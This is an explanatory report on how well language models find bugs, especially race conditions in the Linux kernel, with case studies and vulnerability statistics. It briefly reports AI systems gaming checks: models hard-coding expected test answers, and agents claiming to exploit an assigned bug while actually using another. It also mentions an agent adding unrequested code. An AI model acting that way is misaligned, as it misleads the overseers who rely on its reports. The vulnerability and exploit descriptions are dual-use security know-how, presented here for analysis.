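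Another experiment suggests that the model depended more on clear instructions than on the tools. Claude wrote a working test for only one of ten suspected faults when it had the relevant code but no instructions on the steps a test needs. With the instructions and the whole codebase, it found the relevant code itself and succeeded in nine cases, using about four times as many tokens as usual.

In six cases, Claude failed to write a test that the researchers could write by hand. One main cause was that it invented functions or used the wrong types, often because it relied on knowledge of older versions or related systems. Repeated repairs then went into correcting these errors. One would expect such errors from a model that falls back on its training data when the code in front of it is slightly different.

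### Dismissing false alarms

Themis uses tools to confirm bugs. Proving that a suspected bug is impossible is harder, because it requires showing that no execution is harmful, whereas one harmful execution is enough to confirm a bug.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a bug in an Android audio driver that an earlier LLM-based filter and a human reviewer both missed. The code reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is above 16, and uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to an array of 16 items. The check makes a warning about writing past the end of the array seem plainly false, but the number has 64 bits when the code checks it and only 32 when the loop uses it. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17 when the code drops the upper 32 bits, so the loop writes one item too many.

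Li and colleagues built Evident, a system in which the model writes a small C program that sets up the data the suspicious code needs and then calls that code. A static analyser called Eva, not the model, then checks whether the error can occur in this program. Eva tracks ranges of possible values, so it can cover every input at once. It needs the smaller program because it could not do this precisely for the whole Linux kernel.

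Eva analyses the model's program and not the original. If the model's program limits the number in the audio driver to between 0 and 16, Eva will correctly find no error in that program, and the real bug will go undetected. Evident therefore requires the program to give each numeric input the full range of its type. It also checks that the program does not narrow this range before it calls the driver, and that the analysis reaches the suspicious line without skipping any reported steps. If a program fails a check, the model revises it. If no version passes, Evident keeps the warning.

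The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All results in the table are for GPT-5.5.

| Method | Final decision | False alarms dismissed, out of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
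| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
| Evident, but the model sees Eva's result and decides | model | 98 | 4 |
| Evident, but the model chooses input ranges and nothing checks them | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Evident | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Telling Codex to be careful helped, but it still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs. GPT-5.5 dismissed four real bugs even when given Eva's result. In three, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it rejected Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe. With three other models, Evident dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again no real bugs. A weaker model left more warnings unresolved but did not make the results less safe.

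The true miss rate may be above zero. With only 40 real bugs, a rate of 7% would still produce no misses about one time in twenty. All but one of these bugs came from one detector and two groups of drivers, and the researchers developed their checks on programs that another model had written for the same 200 warnings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake outside the three checks could still hide a bug.

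All the warnings concern memory and integer errors, so they are only indirect evidence about data races. But the same asymmetry applies to races, and more strongly, because threads can interleave in many ways.

### Whether models should judge programs at all

Li and colleagues conclude that program analysis should be used to establish what a program does, and that models should help make that analysis possible. They cite the missed bugs, and also argue that a model's explanation gives a developer little to verify. By contrast, a developer can inspect the small program, the check results and Eva's output, and run them again.

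*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) argues that developers should automatically check as many aspects of a model's work as they can, because nobody can trust a model to do a part of the job well if it is free to do that part badly. John Regehr, who builds tools for testing compilers, calls any program that does such a check an executable oracle. His example is the C compiler written by Claude, discussed earlier, which passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. He thinks Claude would have fixed them if the developers had included tools that generate endless random test programs.

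Regehr also had Codex write rules that a compiler uses to infer facts about a value before the program runs. On its own, Codex was "not bad at this, but not great". He then gave it one tool that checked whether a rule was ever wrong and another that measured how much a rule could establish. Codex needed both, because it could satisfy the first alone with a rule that claims nothing and the second alone with a rule that claims too much. The resulting rules were better than any he had seen in LLVM or in his own group's research. His report is informal and gives no figures, but if the rules were better than the published ones, Codex cannot simply have copied them.

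Letting the model decide can be more efficient. BugLens with GPT-5.5 judged 76.5% of the warnings correctly, compared with 71.0% for Evident, because it dismissed more false alarms. After filtering, BugLens leaves 59 warnings, 26 of them real, and Evident leaves 98, 40 of them real. A team that reads all the remaining warnings finds 14 more bugs with Evident, but a team that reads only 50, picked at random, would find about 22 with BugLens and 20 with Evident. The choice therefore depends on how many warnings people will read and how much harm a missed bug does.

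The comparison may also soon be out of date. Codex could read the kernel's source code but was not given Eva to run, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Claude Opus 4.7, working without tools, judged data races almost without error on the SV-COMP programs described earlier, though those programs are far smaller than a kernel. Later models may make few enough mistakes for their verdicts to be useful on their own, at least where a missed bug does little harm.

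Checking tools have gaps too, and these matter most when the model is weak. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, only about 0.5% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, as it might be on a very unfamiliar task, about two thirds of them are wrong. Retrying until a program passes does not change this proportion. Regehr has also seen models exploit such gaps, for example by hard-coding the expected answers to particular tests.

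Some faults have no automatic check. Regehr lists poor overall design, duplicated code and some security mistakes, such as misuse of encryption functions. He once asked a coding agent for a small addition to LLVM, and it also wrote an elaborate system for coordinating threads. LLVM runs in a single thread, so the system was unnecessary, but a race detector would not have flagged it.

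## Long-hidden concurrency bugs found in real software

A model may have learned the answers to public test suites during training. Finding a bug that nobody has reported therefore looks like good evidence that a model can do more than recall, because no answer has been published. Since 2025, LLMs have helped to find several races in the Linux kernel, some about ten years old. Kernel developers have fixed many of these bugs, so there is little doubt that they were real. It is less clear how much of the work the models did and how different the bugs were from those in their training data.

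### A user who logs off too early

The best-documented case is Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (May 2025). Heelan tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files with other computers over a network, and it found a use-after-free he had not known about. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly described an LLM finding a bug of this kind before. ksmbd has been part of Linux only since 2021, so the bug was at most about four years old.

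When someone logs in, the server creates a session with a pointer to an object describing the user. A client can attach a second connection to the same session, and the server may handle requests from both connections at once. The bug appears when the client logs off on one connection while the server is still handling a request from the other.

| Step | Thread for connection 1 | Thread for connection 2 |
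|---|---|---|
| 1 | | starts to write a file for the user |
| 2 | receives the request to log off | |
| 3 | waits for connection 1's other requests to finish | |
| 4 | frees the user object | |
| 5 | | reads the user object |

A common protection is a reference count, which records how many threads are using an object. The program frees the object only when the count is zero. The second thread adds one to the session's count, but the user object has no count of its own. The first thread waits before freeing the user object, but only for requests on its own connection. Each piece of code looks reasonable separately, and to recognise the bug, a reader has to consider them together and know that two connections can share a session. Heelan reproduces a report in which o3 explained all of this.

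He came across this bug while testing o3 on another use-after-free in the same server, one he had found by hand in the code for Kerberos, a login system. If someone logs in to a session that is already valid, the server frees the old user object. The programmer apparently assumed that a new object would always replace it or that nothing would use the old one again, but neither is guaranteed.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which covered the login command, the functions it calls (to a depth of three) and the handling of connections. In the prompt, Heelan described the server, asked for use-after-free bugs, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code. It found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 of 100, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

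Heelan also counts 66 runs in which o3 reported no bug, and 28 false positives. With the 8 correct reports, these add up to 102 for 100 runs, so either one of the figures is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report.

He then gave o3 the code for all the server's commands, about 12,000 lines, and it found the Kerberos bug in only 1 of 100 runs. Reports from the other runs included the log-off bug. He estimates that these runs produced about 50 false reports for every real one.

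If each run has a probability *p* of finding a bug, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance, a developer would need 28 runs if *p* is 8%, and 230 if it is 1%. This assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable because each one starts afresh from the same prompt. The estimate of 230 is very rough, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 40 to about 9,000. For some bugs, the rate may be zero, in which case more runs would not help.

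The bug and the model were the same in both experiments, so the bug was equally familiar to o3 each time. The extra code must have caused the drop from eight successes to one, unless it was chance (a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty). A bug that a model misses in a large program may therefore be quite ordinary.

o3's understanding of the Kerberos bug also varied from report to report. Heelan's own repair was to set the pointer to null right after freeing the object. He realised that this was not enough when he read o3's report on the log-off bug. The log-off code already did this and was still faulty, because another connection can use the freed object in the short time before the pointer is set to null. When he went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug, he found that some proposed the same inadequate repair, while others explained why it would fail. o3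 could evidently work out the effect of a second connection, but did not do so reliably.

### Races found in 2026

By 2026, models could run programs and test whether the possible bugs they identified were real. The table lists four races in the Linux kernel whose discovery involved such a model or an undisclosed AI system. CVE numbers identify entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities.

| Part of the kernel | Age of the bug | Model | Human part in the search | Confirmation |
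|---|---|---|---|---|
| epoll (CVE-2026-43074) | about 3 years | Claude Mythos | unclear | entry in the CVE list |
| XFS (CVE-2026-64600) | 9 years | Claude Mythos Preview | researchers chose the type of race to look for | the security firm Qualys |
| traffic control (CVE-2026-53264) | 2 to 3 years, or more than 8 | undisclosed | a researcher guided the search | kernel developers, and a second finder |
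| TCP connections (CVE-2026-98432) | almost 11 years | unreleased Claude model | unclear | the kernel's vulnerability team |

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for bugs using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible bugs, and either reported a bug with a demonstration or concluded that there was none. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

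Carlini and colleagues write that the model exploited "subtle race conditions" in Linux and other systems, but none of the three discoveries they describe in detail was a race. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because the tool AddressSanitizer detects these while a program runs, which separates real bugs from imagined ones. The tool helps less with races, because the harmful interleaving has to occur during the run.

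Programs use epoll to find out which of their many files and connections are ready for use. Notebookcheck reports that a change made in 2023 introduced two races into about 2,500 lines of epoll code. Mythos found one race but missed the other, which the researcher Jaeyoung Chung found. Since both races came from the same change to the same short piece of code, unfamiliar code is a poor explanation for the miss. A model that finds such bugs in only some of its runs, as o3 did, will miss some by chance. The second race also requires two threads to collide within about six machine instructions. Mythos might have identified it as a possible bug but discarded it after failing to trigger it, although the narrow timing does not make the race harder to notice in the code.

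In the XFS case, the researchers told the model what to look for. XFS is a file system, and the race is in its copy-on-write code, which lets files share stored data until someone changes one of them. Linux Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* reports that Qualys found the race in a research project using Mythos Preview. Heath Callahan writes in Forkast that Qualys asked the model to look for a race like Dirty COW, a famous Linux bug that became public in 2016 and also involved copy-on-write. The model found the flaw and demonstrated it, and Qualys checked the result. Schmalbach's *Qualys Says Claude Mythos Preview Helped Find CVE-2026-64600 in Linux XFS* describes the search as a manual audit that included the model, which suggests that people played a larger part. In either account, the model was looking for a known type of race and had to recognise a place in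 XFS where something similar could happen. Its training data almost certainly contained many explanations of Dirty COW.

The race in Linux's traffic-control code, which decides when to send network packets, breaks a well-known kernel rule. The code uses read-copy-update (RCU), which lets threads read shared data without waiting for a lock, so a thread that removes an object must postpone freeing it until every thread that may still be reading it has finished. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* explains that one function read a table's entries under this rule, while another could free an entry without waiting. The fix made the second function wait before freeing an entry.

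Lee Jia Jie had not worked on the Linux kernel before he found this race as an intern at the security firm STAR Labs. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), he writes that AI helped him discover the bug, produce a test that made it visible, and trigger the race more reliably. He also found the AI "still lacking in reasoning ability" and considered his own judgement crucial. He did not name the system. The Hacker News (2026) points out that without the model, the prompts or a record of the exchange, nobody can separate the AI's contribution from Lee's.

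The age of this bug is also uncertain. Lee puts it at two to three years, but the official list of affected versions begins with Linux 4.14, from November 2017. Kernel developers fixed the bug in June 2026 and credited another researcher, Kyle Zeng, who had reported it independently. His report came under the name KyleBot, which Infosecurity Magazine calls an AI system and The Hacker News describes as Zeng's online handle. It is therefore unclear whether AI also made this independent discovery.

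The race in TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, is the oldest of the four. It entered Linux with version 4.4, in January 2016. The faulty code sets up connections over IPv4. During setup, two processor cores can work on the same data, and one may free memory that the other is still reading. Anthropic announced on 27 October 2026 that an unreleased Claude model had built a working attack on the bug. The kernel's vulnerability team had already published the bug on 15 October, according to ASCII.jp's *Linuxに深刻度9.8の脆弱性、認証なしでroot権限奪取 AnthropicのAIが攻撃を実証*.

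Journalists describe the attack in more detail than the discovery. Heute's *Linux-Lücke*, citing the German site heise, reports that Claude found the bug during systematic tests. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* reports that Claude wrote the attack after an initial instruction. Neither explains how much help Claude had in finding the bug. Heute also notes that the code for IPv6, the newer addressing system, does not have the bug. If the two versions are otherwise similar, a reader could notice the fault by comparing them, which would take less understanding than working out how the memory should be protected.

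According to the Russian report *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* (2026), Red Hat rated the bug 5.9 out of 10 instead of 9.8 because an attacker would struggle to get the timing right. The same rare timing probably helped the bug survive almost eleven years of testing.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger search, in which a new model examined the Linux kernel. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* gives the model's name as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. Some agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. Others searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each bug in isolated virtual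 machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%. Further agents then tried to show that the most promising bugs could give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and succeeded with 948 distinct flaws.

This is a large improvement on Heelan's ratio of about one real report in 50. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* adds that incorrect analysis apparently accounted for only 3% of the reports that the agents could not reproduce. If so, about 18 of the 2,308 reports were wrong in that sense. But the two searches are not directly comparable, because o3 read the code once without tools, while OpenAI used several groups of agents with virtual machines.

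The press coverage does not report how many of the 948 flaws were races. In Qu's study of kernel bugs, just under 1% were races. The same share here would be about nine, but that is only a rough guide because OpenAI selected flaws that give an attacker control.

The method may also have left out races in particular. Many kernel concurrency bugs cannot appear in Syzbot's virtual machines. OpenAI's machines may have been different, but agents that have to trigger a bug in a virtual machine will probably confirm a smaller share of races than of simple memory errors. The 584 reports that the agents failed to reproduce may include some real races.

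Some of the 948 flaws were known by the time the search ended. After ten days, developers had patched 61, patches for 43 more were in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 43% of the total. Help Net Security presents the patches as a quick response by the developers, whereas TechRadar takes them as a sign that not all the flaws were new. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every demonstration and patch before sending anything to the developers.

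Their checks also found that, in an early run, the agents had used a different, unknown bug in 20 of the 200 cases where they claimed to have successfully used the assigned one. Such a demonstration proves that the kernel has some flaw, but not that the model's explanation is right. OpenAI then added a separate check that each demonstration used the intended bug.

### GhostLock and other old bugs that were not races

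GhostLock, a bug that lasted in Linux from 2011 to 2026, sounds like a concurrency bug because it was in the code that manages locks. Dong (2026), in *rtmutex*, explains the cause in his message about the fix. When a thread stops waiting for a lock, a helper function removes it from the queue and clears the record of what it was waiting for. The function assumed that the running thread was the waiting one, which is usually true, but in one situation the kernel calls the function on behalf of another thread. The function then cleared the wrong thread's record and left the waiting thread with a pointer to memory that the kernel would later reuse.

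This mix-up happens whenever the kernel takes that path, regardless of timing, so GhostLock's main cause was not a race. One side effect is closer to a race, because the function also changes the waiting thread's data without holding the lock that protects it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43499* (2026) classifies GhostLock as a use-after-free, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43499* (2026) places it in a category for expired pointers. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* summarises the fault as a function reused by a caller it was never written for, which can happen in a single-threaded program.

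GhostLock may still be a good example of what AI can find. Nebula Security credits its AI tool VEGA with the discovery, according to Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*. However, the version of the fix in the Linux kernel mailing list's *rtmutex* lists four people as reporters, but not Nebula or VEGA, so it does not confirm VEGA's role.

Several other widely reported bugs were old but had nothing to do with threads. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes the oldest Linux bug that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported in early 2026, which had been there for 23 years. It was in code that handles requests to lock files, but it was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. mathewsachin (2026) lists it with four other confirmed bugs from the same search, including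 a use-after-free in ksmbd, the file server Heelan examined. This bug is in the code that runs when a client disconnects and resembles the log-off bug, but the description is too short to tell whether it needs two threads.

The 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD was an arithmetic bug. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that another computer has received. A missing check allowed a number so far out of range that it counted as too low in one comparison and too high in another. The program then deleted the only entry in the list and tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one. The missing check had seemed harmless because nobody had connected it with the second comparison.

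The model also found a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each picture and keeps a table of which section each part of the picture belongs to, with the value 65,535 meaning "none". The program would therefore confuse section number 65,535 with an empty entry. Nobody noticed because normal videos have only a few sections per picture. Automated tests had run this code for years, but their random videos would almost never contain enough sections to reach that number. To find both bugs, the model had to combine facts from different parts of the code. This makes them relevant to generalisation, but they are not evidence that the model can reason about interleavings.

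### How new an unknown bug is to a model

Carlini and colleagues argue that an unknown bug cannot have been in the training data, so a model that finds one must have made a genuine discovery. This is true of reports of the bug, but the Linux source code is public, so the models had probably read the faulty lines many times. This may have helped them understand the code, but it may also have made the bug harder to notice, since the lines appeared in the training data as ordinary working code.

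The training data probably also contained many similar bugs. Qu counted over a thousand repaired race conditions in the kernel's public history, usually with the developer's explanation. Freeing an object while another thread is still using it is one of the best-known mistakes in systems programming. Heelan's bug was new because it combined this mistake with a session shared by two connections and a log-off command that waits for only one of them. Finding it meant generalising to a new combination of familiar parts, as in the earlier example of locking patterns and object lifetimes. A model that could only look up known bugs would not have found it. But the discovery does not show that o3 could recognise a type of bug that nobody had described.

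Researchers often narrow the gap further by giving the model a hint. Heelan asked for use-after-free bugs, and Qualys asked for a race like Dirty COW. OpenAI describes a system that does this deliberately by collecting old vulnerabilities, extracting the pattern of each, and searching other programs for related flaws. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but each discovery is then close to an example the model has just been given.

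Anthropic has tested directly whether models recall bugs or work them out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 logic bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, in four widely used pieces of software. The models received the source code from before each fix and had to submit inputs that revealed the bug. An input counted if the fixed program gave a different result from the unfixed one. Each model had three attempts per bug. Separately, the researchers asked the models about each bug without showing them code.

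Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. For these models, finding one of the older bugs is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. The next table separates the nine bugs that no model recalled from the other twelve.

| Model | Found, of the 12 that some model recalled | Found, of the 9 that none recalled |
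|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found more than half of the bugs that no model recalled, so recall is unlikely to explain all of its success. It did better on the twelve bugs that at least one model recalled, but so did Opus 4.5, which had recalled none of them. Those twelve may be easier to find, in which case the difference does not measure how much recall helped. The numbers are small, and a model that cannot recall a bug when asked about it by name might still recognise it in the code.

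In the same test, Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code when the researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to follow, but only 11 when it had to infer the rule. Many logic bugs break a rule that is specific to one program. The basic rule for data races and use-after-free bugs is the same everywhere, so a model has already learned it in training, but it still has to work out which lock or reference count is supposed to protect which object. None of the 21 bugs came from the Linux kernel, so the result may not carry over to races there.

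A model can also find a bug by guessing. A program that flagged every line where the kernel frees an object would flag the log-off bug along with thousands of harmless lines. Heelan had to pick the log-off report out of a large number of false ones, so it is weaker evidence than if o3 had produced it alone. But the report identified the second connection, the missing count and the incomplete wait, and a lucky guess would be unlikely to get all three right. This case doesn't show how often models find such bugs across many projects, or how many failed searches go unpublished.

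The four races of 2026 were all in code that was at least two years old, and the descriptions of three of them match familiar mistakes with shared memory or copy-on-write. Better evidence of generalisation would come from code written after a model's training cutoff that uses a new kind of locking scheme. To recognise a violation, a model would have to learn the scheme's rules from the code or its documentation.

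## What the number of discovered bugs does and does not show

A few well-documented discoveries in the Linux kernel don't show how often models find bugs. Counts of newly reported bugs cover thousands of cases and rose steeply in 2026. But a count also depends on how much people spend on searching, how many old bugs are left to find, and how developers report them. A rise is therefore weak evidence that models can handle unfamiliar code.

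### Vulnerability reports in 2026

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the pace of discovery in several fields before and after January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose the most. The table gives the number of entries in the public CVE list for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the browser Firefox and Microsoft's products.

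| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Marked as AI-found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 (42%) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 (46%), possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 (1.3%) |

If the same pace continued all year, cURL would end 2026 with about eight times as many entries as in 2025, OpenSSL with eleven times and Microsoft with two and a half times. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

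The last column does not reliably show how many bugs AI found. Of the 15 marked cURL entries, 14 are marked because the finder works for an AI security company, not because the report describes the use of AI. Microsoft's share is probably too low. *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) announced 16 vulnerabilities that the company's own AI system had helped to find, and in July Microsoft told customers to expect larger updates because of AI.

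The rise includes serious vulnerabilities, so minor bugs alone do not explain it. Epoch AI counted only vulnerabilities rated high or critical, from 21 large organisations and projects. It found about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Mythos Preview was announced. Monthly figures are uneven because companies publish in batches. Microsoft's July update alone contained 622 vulnerabilities of all ratings, three times its previous record, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

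The AI-marked bugs in cURL, however, tended to be less serious than the others. Twelve of the 15 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the security firm VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. CyberScoop reports that attackers had used 14 of these (1.3%), the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. By that measure, AI-found bugs matter about as much as others, though attacks often come months after a bug becomes public.

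### Firefox's 271 fixes

In April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A high rating usually means that a bug causes a dangerous type of crash, such as a use-after-free, but Mozilla does not generally check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Two of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla made public as examples describe race conditions.

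Mozilla's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The 423 include the 271 and another 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing.

These numbers are hard to compare with METR's because Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally. Three CVE entries for Firefox 150 together cover 316 bugs. If each bug had its own entry, METR's 2026 figure for Firefox would be about 650 instead of 342. The grouping may also explain why METR found AI credits on so few Firefox entries.

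The 271 fixes also do not measure how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models. A commenter on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), an article about the announcement, points out that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities for Firefox 148. Another replies that a fair comparison would run both models on the same code under the same conditions. Mozilla had greatly improved its harness in the meantime, and it credits both the harness and the models for the increase.

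Mozilla also states that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. Such researchers are few and their time is expensive, so the model's advantage was probably that it searched more thoroughly, which does not require recognising a new kind of fault.

### Spending, false alarms and old bugs

Each run of a model finds a given bug only some of the time, so spending more on runs turns up more bugs even if the model stays the same. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so the budget for such searches has grown along with the models' ability.

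A count of confirmed bugs also leaves out false alarms. In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that Anthropic did not disclose how often the model wrongly flags sound code. Anthropic had reported that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. That figure covers only bugs the model had already selected and checked, so it does not measure how often its first guesses were wrong.

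Checking suspected bugs with tools can remove most false alarms. In Mozilla's early trials, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only read the code, and they produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's later harness lets the model write and run a test for each suspected bug, and discards those that cannot be reproduced. Mozilla also confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent it from tests of Opus 4.6.

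Models can help find many real bugs even if they often report bugs that don't exist. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that eight frontier models produced many false positives when they read the source code of five test applications. The researchers also used their approach to find more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. They conclude that an automatic check must confirm the models' reports. Their tests did not include Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.8.

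Finally, a new search method finds more bugs at first because old ones have accumulated. Suppose a program contains 1,000 old bugs, its developers add 20 a month, and a new tool can find 30% of both the old and the new bugs. The tool will find 300 bugs on its first run and then about six a month. The count falls by 98% although the tool is as good as before. If searches in 2026 are mainly clearing such a backlog, the steep rise in discovered bugs will not last, and a later fall would not mean that the models had got worse.

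### Mathematics and optimisation

METR found a less certain acceleration in mathematics. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but papers vary too much in importance for their number to measure discovery. Fixed lists of open problems are a better measure. AI helped settle three listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR still considers this weak evidence of a faster pace because it involves so few problems.

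METR looked at seven long-running efforts to make programs or methods more efficient and found no clear acceleration. One is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems have made five credited contributions to it, which account for a small share of the total progress. Another program, the chess engine Stockfish, has improved at a fairly steady rate since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

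*How much has discovery accelerated?* offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields:

- People may simply have spent more on looking for vulnerabilities, with AI or with older methods.
- LLMs may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, relative to people, either because of their training or because of the nature of the task.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially improvements to their own AI systems.
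- The data may be worse in some fields, which would hide an acceleration.

Only the second is about the models' abilities, and even that need not involve generalisation. Bug hunting and optimisation are both easy to check automatically, for example by a crash or a measured running time, so a lack of feedback does not obviously explain the difference. One possibility is that bug hunting mostly applies known rules to new places, while improving a heavily optimised program requires a new idea. Another is that people have already found the easy improvements to these programs, whereas many old bugs were in code that few people had examined closely. METR's data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

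### How two bugs produced most of 181 successes

A count of successes may cover very few different achievements, even for one model on one test. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn known bugs in Firefox 147 into working attacks on a version of the browser that lacked some of its main defences. The model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Carlini and colleagues report 181 full successes (72.4%) and 29 partial ones.

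Anthropic's system card for the model adds that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Anthropic then repeated the test without those bugs. The card gives the percentages only in charts, so the table uses the values that an independent summary, *Section 3*, copied from the charts.

| Model and result | All bugs | Without the two bugs |
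|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full success | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full or partial success | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full or partial success | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full or partial success | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The first column agrees with Carlini and colleagues' count, since 181 and 29 out of 250 make 84.0%.

Schneier and Lie describe the 181 successes as "181 usable attacks", which greatly overstates their variety. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview fully exploited four different bugs across both versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 managed only one, and not reliably. This is still a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than a reader would infer from 181 successes.

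The fall to 4.4% does not prove that the model fails on unfamiliar bugs. The two bugs that Anthropic removed may have been much easier to exploit, and some of the others may not allow a full success. Mythos Preview still achieved at least a partial success as often as before. The task also included choosing the most promising bug, which the model did very reliably. To test generalisation, researchers would need to give the model one bug at a time and know which bugs a skilled person could exploit.

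### Software unlike the training data

Most of the software in these counts is popular and much of it is open source, so models have probably trained on its code. Schneier and Lie argue that models do best on this kind of software. They expect Mythos Preview to do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices, custom financial software and older embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). They add that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

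Their essay does not test this claim, and the number of bugs found in each kind of software could not settle it. As a commenter on the essay points out, industrial and medical software is often very insecure. A model might therefore understand such code less well than Firefox's but still find more bugs in it.

Microsoft has tested a system called MDASH on code that was certainly less public. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents, running on several models, to look for bugs, argue about whether they are real, and try to trigger them. The test code was StorageDrive, a small device driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews and has never published. It contains 21 deliberate bugs, including use-after-frees and locking errors. MDASH found all 21, with no false positives.

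This is good evidence that the system can find bugs in a program it has not seen before. But the planted bugs belong to well-known types, and device drivers follow conventions that public documentation explains at length. The test also had only 21 bugs, and a system that detects 87% of such bugs on average would find all 21 about one time in twenty. The result comes from a single run. Microsoft also has an interest in a good score, because it is testing the product with customers.

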